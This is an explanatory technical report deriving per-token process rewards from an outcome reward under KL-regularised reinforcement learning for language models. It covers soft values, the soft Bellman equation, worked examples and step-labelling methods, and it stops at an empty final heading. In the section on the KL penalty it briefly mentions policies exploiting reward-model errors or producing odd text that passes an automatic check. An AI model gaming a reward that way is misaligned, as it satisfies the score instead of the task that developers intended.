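# Step-by-step rewards derived from an outcome reward in KL-regularised language models

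## Background: rewards for answers, rewards for steps, and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train a language model after pretraining. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score usually covers the whole answer. For a mathematics problem, it might be 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Developers would often prefer to score each step of the working, but labelling individual steps is expensive.

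If training also penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, as it commonly does, then the ideal result of that training determines a score for every token of an answer. Anyone with both models can compute this score by comparing the probabilities they give to the token. Real models never quite reach the ideal, and how far this mathematical result carries over to them is a separate and largely empirical question.

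### Writing as a sequence of choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it produces a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ of $T$ tokens, the last of which marks the end. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in the standard reinforcement learning terms of states, actions and transitions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text.

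Call the text so far the *prefix*, and write

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

for the prefix in which the model chooses token $y_t$. The bare prompt is $s_1$, and $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ with $y_t$ on the end. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability; here every policy is a language model. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens:

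$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Once the policy chooses a token, the next prefix is fixed, so all the randomness in the process comes from the policy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, contrasts this with the setting of AI agents that browse the web or run code. There the environment responds between turns, the response can vary, and the agent sees only part of what produced it.

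A *step* of reasoning is a run of tokens, often a single line. The same description works if we treat whole steps as the actions.

### One score for a long answer

An *outcome reward* $R(x, y)$ is one number for a complete response, while a *process reward* is a number for each step or token. Written token by token, an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last.

When a response receives only a single reward at the end, it is hard to work out which choices brought about the result. This problem is called *credit assignment*. Responses have become very long. Zhang puts a typical one at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, while software agents in one reported set-up used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. Some widely used algorithms do not try to divide the credit. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers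 to one prompt, compares each answer's score with the rest of the group, and gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether it belongs to a good idea or a pointless detour.

Reward models, which learn to score answers, face the same difficulty. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that on hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error, so the label "wrong" adds little information. A reward model trained only on such labels has to learn where the errors are without being shown. Checking only the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right result by bad reasoning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still treats credit assignment as the basic challenge in learning step scores from final answers.

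Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a reward model on step labels worked better than training it on final answers. They tested both models by *best-of-N*, which means sampling $N$ solutions and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The step-trained model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of a representative set of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. On fresh science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. The two training sets differed in size and make-up, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model instead of humans to label them. Step supervision again gave better results, at every amount of data.

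Results elsewhere are less impressive. An earlier comparison by Uesato and others, on grade-school problems, found similar final accuracy for both kinds of supervision. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) noted in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards built from automatic labels had until then beaten outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%. They suspected that this was partly because of what those rewards measured.

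### Three things people call a process reward

The literature uses "process reward" for at least three different quantities.

Lightman and colleagues score a step by its *correctness*. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, though the written instructions reserved "positive" for steps that also moved the solution forward. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores a step by the *chance of success* after it, which is the probability that some model continuing from there will reach the correct answer. Setlur and colleagues argue for scoring *progress*, the change in that chance from before the step to after it.

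An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model has a 0.50 chance of solving a problem when it starts.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | yes | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Restates the question | yes | 0.80 | 0 |
| Picks a valid but laborious method | yes | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | no | 0.05 | −0.50 |
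| Works on from the slip to a wrong answer | unclear | 0 | −0.05 |

Restating the question gets full marks for correctness, a high score for chance of success, and zero for progress. The laborious method is correct but still does harm. The last row is unclear because it is hard to say what correctness means after an earlier mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines its labels by the position of the first error for this reason.

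Chance of success and progress have standard names in reinforcement learning. The *value* of a prefix under a policy $\pi$ is the outcome reward one can expect if $\pi$ writes the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(x,y) \mid s_t\right].$$

When $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is exactly the chance of success. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t)$ is the same expectation after the model has also chosen $y_t$. Appending a token involves no chance, and the reward comes only at the end, so $Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

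$$A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t).$$

Progress is therefore the advantage. If we define the value of a finished response as its reward, the advantages along a response sum to $R(x,y) - V^{\pi}(s_1)$, the reward minus the reward expected at the start, because the intermediate values cancel. In the table, the changes sum to 0 − 0.50 = −0.50.

The choice between value and advantage affects which steps a search keeps. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which the search can keep only a few partial solutions. One candidate step starts from a promising prefix and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a weaker prefix and raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the first step, even though it made success less likely, because value depends on the quality of the prefix as well as the step.

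Both quantities also depend on which model finishes the solution. Nearly every step has an advantage close to zero if that model is strong enough to succeed from almost any prefix, or so weak that it fails from all of them. Rewarding the model in training with its own advantages doesn't help either, since Setlur and colleagues show that this reproduces the update that the outcome reward already gives. They measured advantages under a separate policy instead and reported a gain of more than 6% in accuracy over outcome rewards in reinforcement learning.

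### Where step labels come from

One way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. For PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after filtering. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

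*Math-Shepherd* replaces the labellers with sampling. It cuts a solution off after each step, has a model write several completions from that point, and checks their final answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, calculate that a 10-step solution with 8 completions per step needs $10 \times 8 = 80$ samples for one problem. By their measurement, collecting labels this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

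There are two common ways to turn the completions into a label, and both are noisy. *Hard* estimation marks the step 1 if any completion is correct, while *soft* estimation records the fraction that are. Yuan and colleagues object that the hard label overstates the value of a prefix. For example, with 8 completions, a prefix that leads to failure 70% of the time still gets a hard label of 1 about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.7^8$). They also say that soft labels understate the value, because a weak model may never find the correct answer to a difficult problem. But the fraction is an unbiased estimate of the sampling model's own chance of success, so it is too low only as an estimate of a better solver's chance. The estimate is also rough, since all 8 completions fail about two times in three if the true chance is 5%.

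Some variants need fewer resources. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) train a verifier on final answers and use its confidence after each step to produce the labels. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list others, including formal proof tools and mixtures of human and automatic labelling. Gadetsky and colleagues (2026) still cite the cost of expert step labels as the reason for trying to avoid labels altogether.

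### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The shortcut needs one more ingredient. In much of today's training, the aim is to earn a high outcome reward while staying close to a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of how much more probable the policy makes them, in logarithms, than the reference does. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The *KL-regularised objective* is the expected outcome reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

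$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right].$$

The number $\beta > 0$ converts differences in log-probability into units of reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

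*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. The reward in that paper was itself a model, fitted to human comparisons of short texts, and such a model is reliable only on text like its training data. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to such text. It also preserves variety, and it keeps the writing coherent where the reward covers only style. In one experiment that rewarded positive sentiment, letting the policy move further from the reference raised the reward but made the writing less natural. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same main reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

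The direction of the divergence also matters. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that it becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response to which the reference gives zero probability. Training under this objective can therefore reweight the responses the reference can produce but cannot add new ones. In practice this rules out few responses entirely, because language models give almost every string some tiny probability.

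When a program checks the answer, there is no learned reward model to exploit, so the case for the KL penalty is weaker. The penalty still discourages the policy from producing odd text that happens to pass the check.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual implementation, in which the reward comes at the end of the response and the penalty applies to each token as the model writes it. Evaluating a prefix under this objective therefore means counting both the reward it may lead to and the penalties still to come. The ordinary value $V^{\pi}$ counts only the reward. The *soft value* $V^*$ is its counterpart for the penalised problem.

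### Notation

Papers in this area use the same symbols for different models. For instance, Yuan and colleagues write $\pi_\theta$ for their reward model, while most work on reinforcement learning uses it for the policy being trained. Each symbol below has one meaning.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$, $y$, $T$ | prompt, response, number of tokens in the response |
| $s_t$ | prefix: the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the response |
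| $R(x,y)$ | outcome reward |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | reference policy, which stays fixed |
| $\beta$ | weight of the KL penalty |
| $\pi^*$ | soft-optimal policy, the exact maximiser of the KL-regularised objective |
| $\pi_\theta$ | the policy in training by reinforcement learning |
| $\pi_\phi$ | the language model that serves as an implicit process reward model |
| $V^{\pi}$, $Q^{\pi}$, $A^{\pi}$ | ordinary value, action value and advantage under a policy $\pi$ |
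| $V^*$ | soft value |

Yuan and colleagues use "implicit process reward model", or implicit PRM, for a language model that learns from outcome labels through the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, and then scores each token. Later surveys use the term more broadly. Zheng and colleagues apply it to any method that infers step rewards without step labels, including methods in which a model grades its own work, and *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) applies it to step supervision drawn from a model's "internal dynamics". The derivation from the KL-regularised objective covers only Yuan and colleagues' sense, so this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

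## From a reward on the whole answer to a reward for each token

The KL-regularised objective has an exact one-line solution. Splitting it into tokens takes a little more algebra and gives a reward for each token. The argument uses only the rules of probability and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

As a running example, suppose that responses to some prompt have two tokens. The first is A or B, representing two methods for solving a problem, and the reference policy picks each with probability 0.5. The second is the final answer, which the reference policy gets right with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, so it succeeds half the time overall. The outcome reward $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

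### The best distribution over whole responses

Fix a prompt $x$ and leave tokens aside for now. Define a policy over complete responses by

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponential factor makes high-reward responses more likely than they were under the reference. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities sum to 1. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response.

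To show that this policy maximises the objective, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now substitute this expression for $R$ in the objective for the prompt. The reference probabilities cancel:

$$J_x(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

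The policy $\pi$ appears only in the last term. That term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the objective for any other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the best attainable score. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the same proof for general reward functions and reference distributions. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the formula depends only on the objective, not on the training algorithm. Every algorithm for this objective therefore has the same target, $\pi^*$, though an algorithm may fail to reach it.

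In the example with $\beta = 1$, $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.859$. Every correct response becomes $e/1.859 = 1.462$ times as likely as before, and every wrong one $1/1.859 = 0.538$ times as likely.

| Response | $R$ | Probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Probability under $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | 1 | 0.40 | 0.585 |
| A, wrong answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.054 |
| B, right answer | 1 | 0.10 | 0.146 |
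| B, wrong answer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.215 |

The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The multiplier depends only on the reward, so it is the same for correct responses that start with A and those that start with B. But the probability of starting with A still rises, from 0.5 to 0.639, because most correct responses start with A. The token reward comes from this change in the first token's probability.

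### The soft value of a prefix

The *soft value* of a prefix does for partial responses what $\beta \log Z(x)$ does for the bare prompt:

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big) \mid s_t\right].$$

To find the value of a prefix, we average the exponentiated rewards over all the ways the reference policy could complete it, then undo the exponential with a logarithm. At the start, $V^*(s_1) = \beta \log Z(x)$. A finished response leaves nothing to average, so its value is $R(x,y)$.

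The average over all completions equals an average over the next token of the averages that follow it. This gives a one-step recursion:

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{y_t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\big(V^*(s_{t+1})/\beta\big).$$

This is usually called the *soft Bellman equation*. It replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal value with a logarithm of averaged exponentials. One can solve it backwards, from the finished responses to the prompt. The calculation is especially simple for $\exp(V^*/\beta)$, because its recursion is an ordinary weighted average. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), the reference is a Markov chain (each token depends only on the one before), and the backward pass starts from a vector of ones and repeatedly multiplies it by the same matrix.

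For the example at $\beta = 1$:

$$V^*(\text{after A}) = \log(0.2 + 0.8e) = 0.865, \qquad V^*(\text{after B}) = \log(0.8 + 0.2e) = 0.295,$$

$$V^*(\text{start}) = \log\left(0.5\, e^{0.865} + 0.5\, e^{0.295}\right) = 0.620.$$

These numbers are higher than the reference's chances of success, which are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, because $V^*$ is the best score attainable from the prefix onwards, where the score is the reward minus the KL penalty for departing from the reference. The proof for whole responses applies unchanged to completions of a prefix. At the start, for example, $\pi^*$ has an average reward of 0.731 and a KL penalty of 0.111, so its score is 0.620. One can therefore compute the value of optimal behaviour from samples of the reference alone, without first finding the optimal policy.

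### The reward for one token

The probability that $\pi^*$ gives to a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all the responses that begin with it. Those responses share the tokens of the prefix, so the reference probability of those tokens comes out of the sum as a common factor. What remains is the average that defines the soft value:

$$\pi^*(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x)\, \frac{\exp\big(V^*(s_{t+1})/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

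The probability of a single token is the probability of the prefix that includes it divided by the probability of the prefix before it. $Z(x)$ cancels in this division:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\left(\frac{V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the central relation:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \begin{cases} V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) & \text{if } t < T, \\ R(x,y) - V^*(s_T) & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

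The left side is the token's *log-ratio reward*, which can be computed with two language models and one subtraction. The right side is the change in soft value the token causes, which depends on everything that might follow the token. Rafailov and colleagues derived this identity for language models in a slightly more general form, in which each token may also have its own reward.

Adding the log-ratio rewards along a response makes the intermediate values cancel in pairs:

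$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = R(x,y) - V^*(s_1) = R(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

This is the optimum for whole responses again, rearranged. The table gives the token rewards in the example at $\beta = 1$.

| Response | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | +0.245 | +0.135 | +0.380 |
| A, wrong answer | +0.245 | −0.865 | −0.620 |
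| B, right answer | −0.325 | +0.705 | +0.380 |
| B, wrong answer | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 |

The sums are $1 - 0.620$ for a right answer and $0 - 0.620$ for a wrong one, as they should be. One can also check the first column directly against the policies: $\log(0.639/0.5) = 0.245$. Two correct responses always receive the same total, but it is divided differently between their tokens. The token for a right answer receives little after A, where a right answer was likely, and more than five times as much after B, where it was unlikely.

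The reward for a step of several tokens is the sum of the rewards for those tokens. If the step covers the tokens from $y_i$ to $y_{j-1}$, the same cancellation reduces this sum to $V^*(s_j) - V^*(s_i)$. Dividing a response into lines or sentences therefore changes how the rewards are grouped but not their total over any stretch of text.

Totals are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. A correct answer to an easy problem has a small total because $\beta \log Z(x)$ is close to 1, while a correct answer to a hard problem has a larger total. Adding $\beta \log Z(x)$ to the total recovers $R$.

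### What β does to the rewards

The weight of the KL penalty sets the overall size of the step rewards and also changes their relative sizes. The table shows the same calculation for several values of $\beta$, with each entry rounded separately.

| $\beta$ | $V^*$ after A | $V^*$ after B | $V^*$ at start | Reward for A | Reward for B | A, divided by $\beta$ | B, divided by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
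| $\to \infty$ | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 | +0.300 | −0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.208 | 0.512 | +0.295 | −0.304 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.295 | 0.620 | +0.245 | −0.325 | +0.245 | −0.325 |
| 0.1 | 0.978 | 0.839 | 0.931 | +0.047 | −0.092 | +0.470 | −0.916 |
| $\to 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.470 | −0.916 |

When $\beta$ is large, the exponentials are nearly straight lines over the range of the reward, and $V^*$ approaches the ordinary average. To the next order,

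$$V^*(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R \mid s_t] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R \mid s_t]}{2\beta}.$$

After A the variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so at $\beta = 10$ the correction is $0.16/20 = 0.008$, which matches the table. As $\beta$ grows, the step reward approaches the ordinary advantage under the reference policy. This is what Setlur and colleagues call progress, with the reference policy as the model that finishes the solution. The optimal policy also approaches the reference, so the log-ratio tends to zero, but the step reward stays finite because the log-ratio is multiplied by $\beta$.

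As $\beta$ shrinks, the largest reward dominates the average of exponentials, and $V^*$ approaches the highest reward the reference can reach from the prefix. In this limit, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the example, both A and B can still lead to a right answer, so both values tend to 1 and the token rewards tend to 0.

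The shrinkage hides a useful limit. For a reward of 0 or 1, let $p(s_t)$ be the reference's probability of success from the prefix. Then

$$V^*(s_t) = 1 + \beta \log\left(p(s_t) + \big(1 - p(s_t)\big)\, e^{-1/\beta}\right).$$

If $p$ is well above $e^{-1/\beta}$, we can ignore the second term inside the logarithm, and the step reward divided by $\beta$ becomes the change in the log-probability of success:

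$$\frac{V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta} \to \log \frac{p(s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

For A this is $\log(0.8/0.5) = \log 1.6 = 0.470$, and for B it is $\log(0.2/0.5) = \log 0.4 = -0.916$. The values in the table already match both to three decimals at $\beta = 0.1$.

The condition on $p$ matters on hard problems. At $\beta = 0.1$, $e^{-1/\beta}$ is about 1 in 22,000. A prefix with a much smaller chance of success than that has a soft value close to zero, so a step that doubles the chance earns almost nothing. In the small-$\beta$ limit, raising the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 earns $\log 2 = 0.69$ in units of $\beta$, more than the 0.59 for raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. With large $\beta$, the second change earns forty times as much as the first.

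With a 0/1 reward, changing $\beta$ cannot reverse the sign of a token's reward. At any $\beta$, $V^*$ rises with $p$, the reference's chance of success, so a token earns a positive reward exactly when it raises $p$. For the same reason, ranking prefixes by soft value gives the same order as ranking them by $p$.

The limiting policy is also easy to describe. As $\beta$ shrinks, wrong responses lose all their probability and correct ones keep their proportions, so $\pi^*$ tends to the reference policy *conditioned on success*. Imagine sampling from the reference many times and throwing away every wrong response. In the example 80% of the responses left would begin with A, since $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. Bayes' rule then gives the limiting reward without any reinforcement learning:

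$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \log p(s_{t+1}) - \log p(s_t).$$

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, use a closely related formula that compares a token's probability given success with its probability given failure. The right side then becomes a change in log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, instead of a change in log-probability. For A it is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, and for B it is −1.386. The log-odds version treats success and failure symmetrically, whereas the log-probability version, which comes from the KL-regularised objective, gives B a penalty about twice as large as A's reward.

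### Why the reference's own tokens score below zero on average

This asymmetry is general. Average the log-ratio reward over the next token, first with tokens from the reference and then with tokens from the optimal policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \le 0,$$

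$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi^*}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \ge 0.$$

Both lines are the definition of the KL divergence. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the average reward for the first token is $0.5 \times 0.245 - 0.5 \times 0.325 = -0.040$ under the reference and $0.639 \times 0.245 - 0.361 \times 0.325 = +0.039$ under $\pi^*$. Over the whole response, the averages are −0.120 and +0.111.

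Under the reference, the soft value falls on average even though the average chance of success stays the same. Choosing A or B moves that chance up or down by 0.3 with equal probability, but the soft value is a concave function of the chance, so a fall in the chance lowers the soft value more than an equal rise raises it. Under $\pi^*$, rises are frequent enough that the soft value increases on average.

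For any other policy $\pi$, splitting the logarithm gives an average of

$$\beta\, \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The average is positive when the policy is closer to $\pi^*$ than to the reference by this measure of distance. The average score of a batch of text therefore depends heavily on which policy generated it, and we should expect a negative average for reference samples even when many of them are correct.

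Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on pairs of responses through their log-ratios. It is supposed to favour the preferred responses, yet their log-ratios often fall during training. Rafailov and colleagues used the negative average to explain this. Practitioners usually fine-tune the model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference. The preferred responses are then roughly samples from the reference, so their average log-ratio has to fall as the policy moves away from it. In an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell while the gap between them widened. Without the initial fine-tuning, the average showed little trend.

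### Estimating the soft value from samples

The definition of $V^*$ uses completions from the reference. An equivalent formula uses completions from the optimal policy. For any completion of $s_t$, the sum of the remaining log-ratio rewards is $R(x,y) - V^*(s_t)$, so the reference's probability of that completion is the optimal policy's probability times $\exp\big((V^*(s_t) - R(x,y))/\beta\big)$. The reference's probabilities must sum to 1, which gives

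$$V^*(s_t) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\exp\big(-R(x,y)/\beta\big) \mid s_t\right].$$

At the start of the example, with $\beta = 1$, this is $-\log(0.731\, e^{-1} + 0.269) = 0.620$, the same value as before. The minus signs give low rewards more weight in this average, whereas the average over the reference gives more weight to high rewards. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the reference version soft optimism and the $\pi^*$ version soft pessimism. They add that someone who keeps collecting samples while the policy improves would have to shift gradually from the optimistic formula to the pessimistic one.

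The formulas are exactly equal, but their estimates from a finite number of samples can differ. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy in the example fails only about once in 22,000 responses, but those failures account for half of the average in the second formula. A thousand samples would probably contain no failures, in which case the estimate would be 1 instead of 0.931. The reference formula can instead miss rare successes. If a prefix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, its soft value at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.314, but 16 completions from the reference will nearly always all fail, giving an estimate of 0.

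Zhang and colleagues used the reference formula to label steps for a reward model, with 16 completions per step. Their labels lie between the usual soft and hard labels. The soft label is the fraction of completions that are correct. It is the large-$\beta$ limit and, despite its name, estimates the ordinary value rather than the soft value. The hard label is the small-$\beta$ limit. If one of the 16 completions is correct, the soft label is 0.06, the hard label is 1, and the soft value at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.72.

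In best-of-64 selection on 500 MATH problems, the reward model trained on these soft-value labels picked a correct solution for 41.3% of problems, compared with 39.7% for fractions and 40.1% for hard labels. When a stronger model wrote the candidates, the figures were 53.5%, 50.9% and 53.1%. The gains over fractions are hard to attribute to better information about the steps, because with 0/1 outcomes the soft-value label is an increasing function of the fraction. Zhang and colleagues score a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so if a reward model reproduced the labels perfectly, both kinds would select the same solutions. The difference must come from how a reward model fits labels with different spacing, a practical benefit that the theory doesn't predict.

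### Where the relation comes from

The mathematics predates large language models and comes from *maximum-entropy control*, in which an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. Brian Ziebart's 2010 work is the usual source for the optimal policy and the soft value equations. An entropy bonus is a special case of a KL penalty, in which the reference gives all actions equal probability. By 2017 the equations were a standard tool for training neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, published that year, builds on the soft Bellman equation and notes that it becomes the ordinary one, with a hard maximum over actions, as the weight of the entropy term goes to zero.

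Ziebart's version uses *causal* entropy, which matters when the environment is random. Dai and Du (2026) explain the difference in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. The derivation above optimises over all distributions of complete trajectories. In a random environment, this would also reweight the environment's transitions towards favourable outcomes, as though the agent could control them. Maximum causal entropy holds the true transition probabilities fixed, so the recursion takes an ordinary average of $V^*$ over the environment's possible responses. The two approaches give the same result when every transition is deterministic, as when a token is appended to a text.

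Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018) brought the idea from control to text in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*. They started from a training method that gives each complete sequence a target probability proportional to $\exp(R/\tau)$, where $R$ is a score such as the overlap of a translation with a human one and $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$. The method was stable, but when two sequences had different scores, it did not identify which tokens were responsible. So they looked for a target for each token that would be equivalent to the target for the sequence.

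Dai and colleagues required the token probabilities to multiply to the sequence probability, and the value of ending a sequence to equal the immediate change in score from ending it. The second requirement is necessary because adding a constant to the values of all the next tokens leaves their probabilities unchanged. Together the requirements lead to a recursion, which they proved is the soft Bellman equation of a deterministic process whose states are unfinished sequences. They used only entropy, with no reference model, and scored each partial sequence as if it ended there.

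The recursion alone does not supply the values, so they trained a network to estimate them. The network had access to the correct output during training, which made its task easier than generating the output from scratch. They developed two algorithms, one based on matching the token targets and the other on reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus. Each algorithm beat the method it extended on two benchmark datasets.

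Rafailov and colleagues added the reference model in 2024. Until then, direct preference optimisation had treated a whole response as a single action, and they showed that the same training also fits token-level values. In their background section, they write the optimum with $\exp(R)$ in place of $\exp(R/\beta)$, which is correct only at $\beta = 1$. Zhang and colleagues write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$ in their main text.

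The simplest account so far is *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025). An *energy-based model* scores complete objects and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising, as the formula for $\pi^*$ does. An *autoregressive* model, such as nearly every current language model, assigns probabilities one token at a time. The paper sets $\beta = 1$ and absorbs the reference's log-probabilities into the reward. It then converts one kind of model into the other using only the chain rule of probability, and the soft Bellman equation follows. The soft value of the prompt is the logarithm of the partition function, as above.

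Their analysis also shows why nobody computes token rewards this way in practice. Computing a sequence's score from next-token scores takes work proportional to the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary. Computing exact next-token scores from a sequence reward requires a sum over all possible continuations, which is about $10^{2500}$ sequences for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 500. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by searching for a model close to $\pi^*$. Blondel and colleagues prove that if the model's next-token scores are everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the exact ones, its KL divergence from $\pi^*$ is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the response length. This bound loosens as responses get longer, and at 500 tokens an error of 0.01 per score allows a divergence of up to 10.

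Blondel and colleagues tested the theory on models with tiny vocabularies and short sequences, for which they could compute the sums exactly. An energy-based model and an autoregressive one, trained on the same data, reached the same minimum loss, and the conversion between their scores held. At full scale, the network must estimate, from the text so far, a value that depends on every possible continuation. This is harder than learning to score a finished answer, but Blondel and colleagues do not establish how much harder.

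## What the derivation assumes and what the step rewards mean

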